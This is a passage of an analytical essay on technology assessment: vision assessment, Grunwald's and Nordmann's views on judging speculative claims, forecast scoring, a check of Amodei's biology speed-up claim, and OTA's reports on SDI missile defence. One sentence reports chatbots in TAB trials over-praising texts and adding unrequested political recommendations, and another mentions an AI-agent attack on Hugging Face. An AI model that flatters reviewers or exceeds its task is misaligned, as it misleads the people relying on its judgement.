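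Hausstein and Lösch admit that the method of studying effects had also been "blind" to shifts of power in the wider economy, so assessors could see one vision replace its rivals but couldn't explain why. Lösch later proposed combining close observation of how people use a vision with theories about its political and economic setting. That setting may explain most of a vision's success when a very rich company promotes it.

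### Do assessors who redesign visions become advocates?

In the design phase, assessors help change the visions. Schneider describes three practices. Assessors can look for alternatives by comparing visions, using scenarios to question assumptions, and supporting people who have been left out of the debate. They can construct new visions with members of the public, using citizens' juries, art or workshops on what people want to have achieved in ten or twenty years. They can also use the new visions to change decisions, for example by advising a funder not to rely on an oversimplified picture of the future. Techniques for this third practice include "public relations for alternative visions".

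ITAS tried out this kind of work between 2019 and 2022 in a research cluster where about 100 scientists were developing 3D printing. The cluster's public vision compared the technology to Gutenberg's printing press, although this had little influence on daily work in the laboratories. *Transformation through (re-)politicisation of socio-technical futures* (Dobroć and Lösch, 2023) reports that the assessors identified six common narratives about 3D printing. Some of these conflicted. Supporters of eco-efficiency wanted to slow things down, while those who expected the next industrial revolution wanted to speed them up.

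The assessors used these narratives to start discussions between the scientists and outsiders, who then wrote scenarios together. They wanted the participants to ask what would have to change in society before 3D printing could solve social problems, instead of asking which problems it would solve. Sustainability and inclusion emerged as the most important values in the discussions. The assessors had set out to promote much the same values, so it is hard to know how far the participants arrived at them independently.

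The assessors were also insiders, since their study was part of the cluster 3D Matter Made to Order, according to *Sociotechnical Visions of 3D Printing* (Roßmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2021). *Vision Assessment of Scalable 3D Printing*, a page on the cluster's website, states that their tasks included helping the cluster's scientists embed their research in society.

One objection is that people who rewrite a vision have taken a side, which gives others less reason to trust their analysis. Dobroć and Lösch partly agree, writing that through such work technology assessment "becomes an actor in the societal negotiations" and adds to the politicisation of the future. They think assessors cannot avoid this role but can limit the problem by examining their own assumptions.

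In their 2022 chapter *Transformatives Vision Assessment*, Frey and Schneider argue that even an assessor who only analyses visions changes the debate. Choosing a topic draws attention to it, and describing a neglected vision gives it publicity. Asking developers about ethics may lead them to reconsider their plans. Since assessors have influence anyway, they should disclose their values (for Frey and Schneider, democracy and sustainability) and reflect on them throughout the research.

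Frey and Schneider also deny that an open debate requires assessors to keep an equal distance from all sides. Workers and patients often lack the means to develop and publicise their own visions, so helping them do so can make a debate more open.

This last argument is good. It is also true that no study is neutral, but that proves less than Frey and Schneider need, because influence comes in degrees. Asking a developer an awkward question exerts far less influence than campaigning for an alternative. Frey and Schneider want assessors to argue firmly for some visions where necessary, and to form partnerships with the labour and environmental movements. They admit in a footnote that arguing for particular visions can partly close the debate that assessors had tried to open. Disclosure helps readers allow for bias, but it helps less if most assessors share the same values and nobody writes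 a rival assessment.

A better safeguard is to publish the analysis separately, before any redesign begins. A reader who cares more about economic growth than about sustainability could then reach a different verdict from the same evidence. An office that must stay neutral when advising a parliament could skip the design phase. It might not lose much, since earlier researchers had little success in steering technology with guiding visions.

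## How can anyone judge a claim about technology that does not yet exist?

Plausibility is the hardest of the ITAS guide's five criteria to apply to a machine that nobody has built. An assessor cannot test the machine, and the ministry or investor has to decide before anyone can see whether it appears. Grunwald argues in *The epistemological status and cognitive limits of technology assessment* that nobody can know in advance how reliable a forecast is, because a statement about its reliability would be another forecast that needs its own check, and so on without end.

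Grunwald therefore proposes to judge a forecast by the reasons given for it. He concedes that fortune-tellers sometimes make astonishingly good predictions, but their listeners can only believe or reject those predictions. If an engineer explains why batteries will become cheaper, other people can look for mistakes in the reasoning.

Some reasons are much stronger than others. Grunwald separates the consequences that follow from a machine's design from those that depend on circumstances. For example, a petrol engine gives off carbon dioxide whoever drives the car, and an engineer can work this out from the design and confirm it in a laboratory. Sales of the car, by contrast, depend on incomes, laws and tastes, and people may change their plans after hearing a sales forecast.

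### Separating knowledge from supposition

Grunwald calls for an epistemological "deconstruction" of claims about the future, in which the assessor sorts the parts of a claim into four categories by how well anyone knows them. Futures Garden's *Present futures from Grunwald* gives the categories in English. The claim that robots will do half the care work in nursing homes by 2040 can illustrate them.

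1. Established knowledge is what a recognised discipline accepts as knowledge, such as the number of people in the country who are over 60 today.
2. A plausible estimate goes beyond present knowledge but has support from it. The number of those people who will need care in 2040 is an estimate of this kind.
3. Other assumptions are that certain things will stay equal, for instance that families will use nursing homes about as much as they do now.
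4. A mere supposition has no knowledge behind it. If nobody has a robot that comes close to washing a frail person safely, the idea that one will be on sale by 2035 belongs here.

The assessor can then ask how much of the claim remains without the suppositions. In this example almost nothing does, however good the population statistics are, because a need for care does not mean that a robot will exist to provide it. Solid numbers about a problem can make a guess about its solution look better supported than it is.

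Sorting the parts takes judgement, and people will disagree. Someone who expects AI to keep improving at its recent pace may call that expectation a plausible estimate, while a sceptic calls it a supposition. An assessor should also ask what evidence supports the assumptions in the sceptic's own forecast. Someone who says that AGI is fifty years away, for example, is assuming that present methods will stop working or that something else will hold them back.

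Knowledge about a future technology is always incomplete, and people fill the gaps with their values and interests. *Technology Futures*, by acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, states that there are no objective technology futures and that the values and interests behind them should be made explicit. Grunwald has proposed many more questions for uncovering these, about hidden premises, unstated norms and the history of an idea. Mehnert (2024), in *The Futures Circle*, finds them overwhelming for an assessor to take on all at once. The four categories are easier to start with.

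### Images of the future and the future itself

Assessors can deconstruct only what exists now, so they work on what Mehnert and Grunwald call present futures, today's images of the future. For example, they can deconstruct the current image of the energy supply of 2050, but not the supply itself.

Images of the future also become outdated. In a 2011 essay, Grunwald recalls that people in the 1950s and 1960s talked of atomic aircraft, trains and cars, and of using nuclear energy to make deserts fertile. Scientists were still working on plans to mine the Moon in the 1990s. He explains that new discoveries can make the knowledge in such images obsolete, while the other parts lose their appeal as values and the spirit of the times change.

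Grunwald concludes that it is pointless to mock failed forecasts, because all forecasts become outdated. In his view, a scientific image of the future is objective if sound methods produced it, whether or not it comes true. This standard is fair to a careful forecaster who was unlucky, but too generous to one who keeps setting dates and missing them, since repeated misses are evidence that the method was flawed.

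### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

A supposition is much harder to spot in a policy debate that has gone on for years than in a list of four categories. In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) examines the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. He noticed that writers would open a sentence with a possible technology and end it with a consequence that needed attention at once, by which point they were treating an improbable "if" as inevitable.

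Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. He has no objection to the claim that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He objects to dropping the "if" and treating anyone who doubts the research as already complicit in murder, however remote its chance of success.

Another example shows how a trend can hide the "if". A workshop discussed brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed people spell out words by concentrating. The draft minutes recorded speeds of 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, some four years later. According to the minutes, at a similar rate of progress patients might communicate about as fast as natural speech by 2020.

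Two measurements are not enough to support that date. If the speed rose by the same amount every year, it would reach only about 22 letters a minute in 2020. If it multiplied by 20 every four years, it would reach 2,000 letters a minute by 2014, well over twice as fast as people talk. Predicting 2020 requires assuming growth somewhere between these two patterns, and Nordmann quotes no reason for choosing a particular curve. He also doubts that there was a trend to extend, because selecting letters by effort may not be an early stage of transmitting thoughts.

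Nordmann blames part of the confusion on the word "possible". A thing is physically possible if no law of nature rules it out, and technically possible if people can build it. No known law rules out a tiny robot that repairs human cells, but that does not mean anyone can build one.

His deeper complaint is that the burden of proof was reversed for human enhancement. Governments discussed how to respond to global warming only after satisfying themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, he writes, but people who declined to prepare for human enhancement had to defend themselves. *On "not having a future"* (Sand, 2019) describes the same reversal in nanotechnology, where those who wanted to ignore its speculative side had to justify doing so, although little was known about the technology.

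Nordmann also considers ethical concern a scarce resource. While ethicists debated machines that could read thoughts, surgeons were already treating tremors and depression with electrical brain stimulation, which could immediately change a patient's mood. Sand recalls a 1977 meeting of space-colony enthusiasts in Los Angeles, where laid-off workers stood outside with signs that read "Jobs on Earth, Not in Space".

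Nordmann's last argument is that people cannot intelligibly imagine themselves as something other than what they are, so debates about perfecting human beings lack a clear subject. This has little bearing on most claims about AI, because people know what it would mean, for example, to cure a disease sooner.

### Replies to Nordmann

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that if ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would have no ethical guidance when choosing what to work on, and some of the most important ethical projects would be off limits. She argued that people should direct their concern to whatever matters most, however speculative it is, and that this depends on how good or bad an outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

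*Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue, more modestly, that speculation can bring out neglected values, offer new ways to frame an issue, and let people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. Nordmann could accept much of this. He allows philosophers improbable thought experiments, such as Descartes' demon who deceives the senses, provided that nobody takes them for foresight.

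Grunwald looks for a position between the two. He agrees that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, but on two conditions: someone must first establish how much knowledge supports it, and the result can never count as applied ethics, which helps people decide actual cases. He calls this work explorative philosophy. For example, a philosopher could use the idea of a thought-reading machine to ask what privacy is for, but should not draft regulations for the machine.

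This division of labour is sensible, although "never" is too strong if it applies to a topic permanently. One of Nordmann's examples of a premature "if" was that machines might gain so much agency that legislators would have to adjust the criminal code. Since the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, responsibility for an AI agent's actions has been an ordinary question of applied ethics, and people who had thought about it earlier had a head start.

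Nordmann was also too hard on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that anyone who pictured 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann accused him of treating an uncertain outcome as though it were as likely as not. But Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility, which was good advice given how far AI has come in twenty years. Uncertainty alone would have been a poor reason for that advice, however, because nobody in 2006 could rule out an age of abundance from molecular manufacturing either.

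### Do large stakes justify attention to unlikely outcomes?

Roache's reply leads to an argument now common in discussions of AI. An unlikely outcome may still deserve attention, because a small chance of a catastrophe can matter more than a large chance of a nuisance. People insure their houses against fire for the same reason.

An insurer can estimate the risk of a fire from records of thousands of fires, but no such records exist for a technology that nobody has built. Suppose that a future technology could kill a billion people. If the probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss is a million lives, and a very large effort to prevent it would be worthwhile. If the probability is one in a billion, the expected loss is one life. A careful person may be unable to say which probability is closer to the truth, and the conclusion depends on it. Anyone can also make a speculation look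 more urgent by imagining a worse disaster.

Large stakes are a good reason to investigate whether a danger is real, and to take precautions that are reversible and impose little burden. Burdensome or irreversible measures also need evidence about how probable the danger is, partly because they may carry small chances of disaster themselves.

Nordmann's best point is that somebody has to examine the "if" before anyone acts on the "then". The burden of proof falls on whoever wants others to act, including a sceptic who wants a government to drop its precautions. But Nordmann's advice to avoid speculative ethics altogether is mistaken, because some possibilities take years to think through and may become real before people have finished.

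Nordmann suggests distinguishing reasonable extrapolation from speculation by asking whether a scenario underwrites research that already has funding. The AI developers' visions clearly pass this test, but that shows their influence rather than their feasibility, because funders have paid for many things that nobody could build.

### Plausibility judgements and scored forecasts

Grunwald (2015), in *Die hermeneutische Erweiterung der Technikfolgenabschätzung*, explains how the kind of advice an assessor can give depends on what is known. He pictures the possible futures as a cone that widens from the present. If the cone is so narrow that it contains only one future, the assessor can forecast it. If it is wider but has recognisable limits, the assessor can describe several scenarios and look for a policy that would work in all of them. If it has no limits, images of the future provide information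 only about the people who hold them.

Grunwald thinks the middle case is by far the most common, and a judgement of plausibility is most useful there. An assessor can use it to exclude futures that conflict with present knowledge and to find the weak step in those that remain. The assessor can also apply it to vague claims and distant dates without waiting for the outcome.

Judging whether a future is plausible has a serious weakness, though. Later events cannot prove the judgment wrong, because plausible things often fail to happen. Two futures can also both be plausible when one is twenty times as likely as the other, and a ministry dividing its budget needs to know that.

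A forecaster who gives a probability takes more of a risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance that a regulator will approve a certain drug by the end of 2028. A common way to grade such a forecast is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The forecast would score 0.09 if the regulator approved the drug by then and 0.49 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to every question always scores 0.25.

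A single score means little, since events with a probability of 70 per cent should fail to happen three times in ten. After a hundred forecasts at 70 per cent, however, we can check whether about seventy of the events occurred. We can also compare two forecasters who answered the same questions. A forecaster's record is evidence of the kind people rely on when they check the weather, although Grunwald is right that it cannot guarantee the next forecast.

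Scoring forecasts requires a clear question, a deadline and an observable outcome. Many of the most important claims in the developers' visions have none of these, though the dates of some predictions have now passed. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and product launches may still be bad at predicting unprecedented events thirty years away. A forecast can also change its own outcome, as in the earlier case of electricity planning, and a good score may then reflect the forecaster's influence. Nor can anyone determine from scores whether a future is desirable.

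It makes sense to use both deconstruction and forecasting. An assessor can first deconstruct a claim to find the assumption it depends on most, and forecasters can then put probabilities on questions about that assumption.

### Could AI fit a century of biology into a decade?

Amodei's best-known claim about biology can be assessed this way because it contains numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This is a tenfold speed-up if 50 years is paired with 5 and 100 with 10, but the ranges allow anything from fivefold (50 years in 10) to twentyfold (100 years in 5).

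Some of the work in biology involves thinking, such as designing an experiment or analysing its data, and AI might do this very quickly. Some of it involves waiting for cells to grow or for patients to get better. Suppose that a share s of the total time cannot be accelerated, and that everything else runs k times faster. If the work used to take one unit of time, the slow part still takes s and the rest now takes (1 − s)/k. The total speed-up is the old time divided by the new:

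speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers use the same formula, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors. The inputs below are illustrative and do not come from measurements of biological research.

| Share that cannot be accelerated (s) | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
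| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With s at 0.2 and k at 100, a century of progress would take about 21 years, 20 of them spent waiting. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than nine months, while reducing s, the unavoidable share, from 0.2 to 0.1 would save about ten years. The AI's speed still matters, because at k = 10 a tenfold speed-up is possible only if nothing has to wait. Once k is around 100, the claim depends almost entirely on s, which has to be about 0.09 or less for the full tenfold gain.

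Amodei allows for such waiting, which is why he predicts a decade rather than a week, but he expects s in the formula to shrink. He argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect any effect. AI might design drugs that work much better, which would shorten their trials. He cites the Covid vaccines, which regulators authorised in well under a year.

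The parts of the claim fall into different categories in Grunwald's scheme. It is established knowledge that cells and trials take time. The prediction that AI will greatly speed up design and analysis is a plausible estimate, and a stronger one than when Amodei made it in 2024. His claim also assumes that some things stay the same, such as patients' willingness to volunteer for trials. The weakest part is the idea that the unavoidable waiting will fall below about a tenth across all of biology. The vaccines support it for a fast-spreading infection, where researchers soon saw who fell ill, but not for a drug meant to prevent dementia in twenty years' time, unless researchers find an early sign in the body that reliably predicts who will become ill.

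The formula is a simplification because it treats research as a sequence of steps. Laboratories can run many trials side by side, which produces more treatments a year without making any single trial shorter. If progress means the number of new treatments, AI could therefore do better than the table suggests, except where each discovery has to wait for the results of the one before. *Time and Possibility* recommends working out what is possible before choosing a period for it. Here that would mean finding out how long these chains of dependent steps are in each field before giving a figure such as "5 to 10 years".

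Nobody will be able to score Amodei's claim exactly as he made it, because it compares progress with AI to what biologists would have achieved without it. Once AI is in use, we cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. Grunwald points out the same problem with any option that people did not choose. Forecasters can score a narrower question, such as whether the typical time from a drug's first trial in people to its approval will halve by 2032. If it does not, s is probably too large for Amodei's claim to hold, however capable AI has become.

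## How do parliamentary offices assess a technology, and what did they make of missile defence?

Members of a parliament rarely have time to examine a forecast closely, and the people who know most about a new technology often want money for it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that congressional committees too often got their expert advice from the same scientists who would spend the funds. One remedy is parliamentary technology assessment, which a legislature usually assigns to a permanent office that is required to be neutral. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was the first such office, and in the 1980s it had to assess the president's vision of missile defence.

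### From a request to a debate

An OTA study usually began with a request from the chair of a congressional committee, though OTA's governing board or director could also start one. OTA staff often suggested topics to the committees, and one Senate aide interviewed for *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* (Warner, 1984) accused them of constantly lobbying for requests. The paper, written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, is critical of OTA but gives one of the most detailed accounts of how it worked.

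The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Before approving a study, it considered whether the issue was important to the country, whether the technology's effects might be irreversible, and whether OTA could add anything new. Its meetings lasted less than an hour on average, because OTA's staff and the members' aides had usually settled any disagreements beforehand.

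A small team, typically a project director, a senior analyst and a research assistant, then took over. They recruited an advisory panel of 12 to 20 people from science, industry, labour and consumer groups, who met about three times to criticise the work. Outside experts did large parts of the research under contract, and as many as 75 to 100 other people might comment on the draft. The team decided which comments to accept, but the board received a memo with the main criticisms and OTA's answers before it approved the report. A full report took one to two years, ran to 200 or 300 pages and cost about $500,000.

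OTA set out policy options and left the choice to Congress. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, contrasted this with the National Academies, whose experts try to agree on a recommendation. He wrote that members of Congress often want someone they trust to explain the advantages and drawbacks of each option rather than tell them what to do. OTA's staff then briefed members and testified at hearings, where the options became part of the political argument.

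OTA also published shorter background papers, which did not need the board's approval. That exception caused most of the trouble over missile defence.

### Smaller offices and citizens' panels

OTA's budget peaked at $21.3 million in 1995. Its reported staff reached 210 in 1993, a figure that probably includes contractors. According to KIT's *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023), the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Parliament (TAB) has ten researchers and about €2.6 million a year, which also has to pay for its partner institutes and outside experts. Adjusted for inflation, TAB's budget is less than a tenth of OTA's in 1995.

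ITAS, the Karlsruhe institute that developed vision assessment, has run TAB under contract since 1990, so TAB's researchers do not work for the parliament directly. The present contract ends in August 2028. The parliamentary committee for research commissions each study and accepts each report by consensus among the parties. This protects TAB from accusations that it works for one side, but it also means that a governing party could probably stop TAB from studying a project the party favoured.

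TAB's researchers have begun testing AI tools for the review stage. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Mehler, Albrecht et al., 2026) describes three chatbots that played a scientific advisory board, a policy adviser and a panel representing society. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition and statements that sounded like hype. But they praised the text too much and sometimes added unrequested political recommendations, which is a problem for an office that is supposed to stay neutral.

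The European Parliament has had a technology assessment panel of its own members, called STOA, since 1987. The members choose the topics, and outside researchers carry out most of the studies under contract. Politicians are therefore closer to the work than in Germany, and the panel depends more on the contractors it hires.

In all three models, experts assess the technology. The American researcher Richard Sclove objected that OTA sometimes gave the misleading impression that such analysis could be objective, even though framing a study requires value judgements. He also faulted OTA for having no good way to include the informed views of ordinary people.

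The Danish Board of Technology tried to provide one through the consensus conference, first held in 1987 on gene technology. The board recruits about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of the subject. They spend two weekends learning about it and preparing questions, then question experts in public and write a report of their own conclusions for the parliament and the press. Fifteen people cannot represent a country statistically, but they can show what citizens think after hearing the evidence, which an opinion poll does not. Denmark's government stopped funding the board at the end of 2011, and it continued as an independent foundation.

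### Reagan's vision and Carter's test of it

On 23 March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". For decades the United States had deterred a Soviet attack by threatening to retaliate, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union banned nearly all defences against long-range missiles. Reagan imagined shooting the missiles down instead. The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which newspapers called "Star Wars". The administration planned to raise the programme's budget from $991 million in 1984 to about $3.8 billion in 1986.

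OTA expected Congress to ask about the idea, so it hired Ashton Carter, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked for OTA before. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) examined the most futuristic part of the plan, destroying missiles soon after launch with lasers, particle beams and other weapons based in space.

Carter began with the goal, because nobody can tell whether a defence works without knowing what it is for. The administration had stated different goals. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said he wanted a defence that was "thoroughly reliable and total", but his department's chief lawyer later wrote that the purpose was to deter war, not to save lives during one.

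Carter therefore set his own standard, calling a defence near-perfect if it let through no more than 100 megatons, about 1 per cent of the Soviet arsenal. This was generous to the defence, since just 5 megatons on the ten largest American cities could kill several million people.

### Why the attacker had the advantage

The best time to hit a missile is the boost phase, the first few minutes after launch, while its engines are burning. The missile is easy to see then because it is very hot, and destroying it also destroys the ten or so warheads it may carry. After the boost phase, it releases those warheads and possibly many decoys, so the defender has far more to shoot at.

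However, the Soviet Union could shorten this phase. The engines of its big SS-18 missile burned for about five minutes. Studies for the US Defense Department found that a missile the size of the American MX could burn out in less than one minute if it carried 25 per cent less. It would do so at a height of only 80 to 90 kilometres, where the atmosphere blocks some kinds of beam. The Soviet Union could also shield its missiles, build more of them, or attack the satellites.

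Carter found that experts had already identified a countermeasure to every proposed defence. In general, the Soviet Union could build the countermeasures with existing technology, but the United States could not yet build the defences.

Missiles that survived the boost phase would cause a further problem, which Carter explained with arithmetic. Suppose ten warheads are heading for ten missile silos, one for each, and the defender needs to save only one silo. If interceptors never miss, the defender can choose a silo at the last moment and protect it with a single interceptor.

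Now suppose the targets are ten cities and the defender wants to save all of them. The attacker can send all ten warheads to any one city, and a ground-based interceptor protects only the area around it. Each city therefore needs ten interceptors, or a hundred altogether. If the attacker doubles its warheads to twenty, defending the cities takes a hundred more interceptors, compared with one more for the silos.

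In a hypothetical three-layer national defence, Carter assumed that 280 warheads and decoys would get past the first two layers. Each interceptor site in the last layer covered a radius of about 50 kilometres, so covering the country would take more than 1,000 sites. If every site had to be ready for all 280 objects, the United States would have to buy about 280,000 interceptors.

Supporters replied by citing earlier technical successes. Weinberger recalled that Truman's chief of staff had said the atomic bomb would never go off, and that a leading government scientist had dismissed intercontinental missiles. Others pointed to the Moon landings. Carter answered that engineers on those projects had to contend only with the laws of nature, which do not change, while missile defence had to work against an opponent trying to defeat it. A breakthrough might also help the attacker. A powerful X-ray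 laser, for example, might be better at destroying satellites than at protecting cities.

Carter accepted that nobody could prove a near-perfect defence impossible, but he judged the prospect "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should count on it. He was more open to modest goals such as protecting some missile silos, though he thought their value depended on disputed ideas about nuclear strategy as much as on technology.

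Carter was judging the plausibility of a system that existed only on paper. He could do this without knowing which laser would turn out best, because his argument relied on features that almost any such system would share.

### The attack on the paper and OTA's answer

The paper came out on 24 April 1984. The next day, OTA's director, John Gibbons, read large parts of it aloud at a Senate hearing. In June the Defense Department asked Gibbons to withdraw it, citing "numerous errors" and "false conclusions".

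Warner collected the complaints about the paper. Three groups had criticised it on technical grounds: a team from the SDI office, scientists at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and three prominent scientists who wrote to a senator. Warner gives little of their argument. Some critics also accused Carter of revealing secrets. Carter had seen classified studies, but he wrote that the physics was well known and that he could cover the subject adequately without secret material. A Pentagon inquiry into its handling of the paper before publication found nobody there "deliberately culpable".

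The remaining complaint was bias. Carter had co-chaired a forum on space defence for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that opposed SDI.

Gibbons asked three outsiders to review the paper and the Pentagon's criticisms. They were Charles Townes, a physicist who shared the Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser; Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general; and William Perry, a former senior Pentagon official. All three praised the paper and told Gibbons not to withdraw it.

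Warner objected, fairly, that none of the three was sympathetic to strategic defence. Kent was also not entirely independent, because Carter's acknowledgements thank him for help. But Townes often advised Weinberger and had led two studies for the Pentagon, so he was hardly hostile to the department. Perry and Carter both later became secretary of defense.

Warner's complaints about procedure were stronger. The board never approved the paper, and members received it only a day before its release. The paper cost $29,700, $300 below the sum at which the director would have needed the board's permission. Many readers then took one consultant's conclusions for OTA's official view. Warner still thought that OTA did important work and was generally as careful about quality control as similar agencies. He proposed, among other things, printing the criticised department's comments alongside the study.

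### The reports of 1985 and 1988

Two committees had asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for a full assessment, which it published as *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). The assessment's advisory panel included Carter and Frederick Seitz, one of the three scientists who had attacked Carter's paper in a letter. Also on the panel were Robert McNamara, a former defense secretary who opposed SDI, and executives from missile manufacturers. Warner had counted about four opponents for every supporter, but the report gave both sides' arguments in full.

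OTA's conclusion was still close to Carter's. Protecting the American population appeared impossible if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. OTA added that the Reagan administration seemed to agree. Officials were now describing a longer process in which defences would lead the Soviet Union to reduce its missiles by treaty.

OTA was more positive about a limited defence. It thought the technology to protect missile silos was "reasonably well in hand", although other ways of protecting them might be better. It could not say how effective an affordable national system would be without more research on several problems, including survivability and computer software.

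Within months Congress passed a law ordering a study of these two problems. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) sent the classified version to Congress in August 1987, but the public version, *SDI* (1988), did not appear until the following May. The Defense Department refused to release three chapters on countermeasures and survivability. OTA printed their tables of contents and main conclusions anyway and complained that the secrecy "stifles rational public debate".

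Survivability is the defence's ability to withstand an attack on itself. The Soviet Union could probably have fired nuclear-armed rockets at the satellites by the mid-1990s. It could also have attacked while the United States was still deploying them. OTA found that the SDI office had not seriously studied what would happen if both countries had such systems in space. In a crisis, each might then have a strong reason to strike the other's satellites first.

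The software problem was that nobody could test the system in realistic conditions. The telephone network, which was also very complex, had become dependable only after engineers found and corrected its faults over years of use. A missile shield would have to work the first time. OTA thought there was a significant probability that the shield would suffer a catastrophic failure, defined as a loss of at least 90 per cent of its performance, in its first real war.

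The SDI office replied that adequate testing would be possible and that the military had used other systems, such as the Minuteman missile and the Navy's AEGIS ship defence, without testing them completely. This is partly reasonable, since no weapon is tested perfectly, but a country that gave up the threat of retaliation would depend on its missile defence much more than on any one ship. OTA printed this and other replies next to its findings, much as Warner had recommended.

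The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* overstated OTA's finding by reporting that catastrophic failure was likely. OTA had called the probability "significant", which it defined only as large enough to take seriously. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* rejected the claim that reliable software was infeasible.

By this time the goal had changed again. The SDI office told OTA that neither it nor Reagan had ever aimed for a leakproof shield. The office proposed to build the system in three phases, the first meant only to make Soviet planners less confident about the result of an attack. OTA estimated that this phase might be ready between 1995 and 2000 and might stop anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads.

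OTA gave Congress five options. It could accept the office's plan to decide in the early 1990s, start developing whatever was available immediately, or wait until research had shown that the later phases would work. It could also return to the smaller research programme from before 1983, with or without more work on protecting missile silos.

Congress never formally chose between them. It kept paying for research but gave the SDI office much less than it wanted. Members were also considering budget deficits and the 1972 treaty, so nobody can say how much of the shortfall was due to OTA.

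### How the judgements look today

The United States never built the shield, and no country yet has a defence that could stop thousands of warheads. The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 and turned mainly to defence against shorter-range missiles. The United States later installed a few dozen interceptors in Alaska and California to stop a small attack by a country such as North Korea. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered work on a new national shield, later named Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space.

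Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. This gives OTA a little too much credit, because its judgement was never tested. Congress never fully funded the missile shield, so it was never put to use, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 before anyone could find out how hard it would have tried to defeat the shield.

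There is better evidence for Carter's narrower doubts about beam weapons. Physics Today's *Postscript* (1987) reports that by 1987 the SDI office itself was emphasising interceptors that destroy a missile by colliding with it, and largely limited the beams to telling warheads from decoys. Carter's arithmetic about cities does not depend on the technology of 1984, although cheaper interceptors would make the numbers less daunting.

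Part of the software finding is now out of date. Programmers have much better tools than they had in 1988, when OTA saw little prospect of rapid improvement. However, it is still impossible to rehearse a full nuclear attack.

Some critics of SDI were wrong about arms control. McNamara claimed that it was "wholly impossible" to have both good agreements and the SDI programme as it stood (quoted in National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). Yet while SDI was still running, the two superpowers signed a treaty in 1987 to abolish their intermediate-range missiles and another in 1991 to reduce their long-range weapons. Carter had also doubted that SDI would fit easily with such reductions. OTA's 1985 report did better, because it treated SDI's effect on Soviet willingness to negotiate as an open question. SDI did not necessarily cause the treaties, since the Soviet Union also had a new leader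 and a failing economy.

### Do legislatures use these studies?

TAMI, a European research project in the early 2000s, developed a widely used way to classify the impact of technology assessment. An assessment can lead people to learn something, form or revise an opinion, or take action. Each of these changes can concern the technology itself, its effects on society, or policy. This gives nine kinds of impact, and passing a law falls under only one of them, action on policy.

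OTA's work on missile defence had effects of all three kinds. It gave the public a readable account of a subject that few people outside defence understood. Senators and journalists used Carter's paper to argue against SDI. The clearest action was the law ordering the 1988 study, which took up two problems that OTA had identified. The law led only to another assessment, but it still put OTA's findings to real use.

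Such a typology can stop people from dismissing a study just because no law followed. It also makes success easy to claim, because somebody learns something from almost any report. To show that it made a difference, an office needs evidence of what members would have believed or done without its work, and such evidence is rarely available.

Offices usually count activities and mentions instead of measuring their own influence. TAB's annual report for 2023 lists eight completed projects, two plenary debates on its reports, six presentations to committees and 12 mentions in parliamentary papers. These numbers show that politicians encountered the work, but not whether it changed anyone's mind.

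The most common complaint about OTA was that its reports came too late. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. Supporters replied that OTA also helped members through briefings, testimony and informal conversations long before a report was finished. Holt said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful, but they may have come too late for the votes they were meant to inform. TAB now offers short studies for urgent topics, and it completed one on ChatGPT in about two months in 2023.

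### Why Congress closed OTA

Republicans won control of both houses of Congress in November 1994 and promised to shrink government. Their leaders soon announced that they would abolish OTA, and Congress stopped its funding in 1995. By then OTA had produced about 750 assessments and other publications.

The main argument in the debate was that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated other agencies' work. Representative Ron Packard, who led the effort in the House, admitted that OTA had "done a good job" but said that other agencies could do the same work. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* points out that people had raised very similar objections before the office existed.

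OTA's defenders said no one else could do its work. Senator Daniel Inouye described the congressional audit office as a body of accountants, not scientists, and said the Congressional Research Service was busy answering members' questions. Some Republicans also wanted to save OTA's work, and one of them, Representative Amo Houghton, proposed moving most of its analysts to the research service and cutting their budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate's appropriations committee opposed such a move, fearing that merging two such different bodies would harm the research service, and the final law did not include the transfer.

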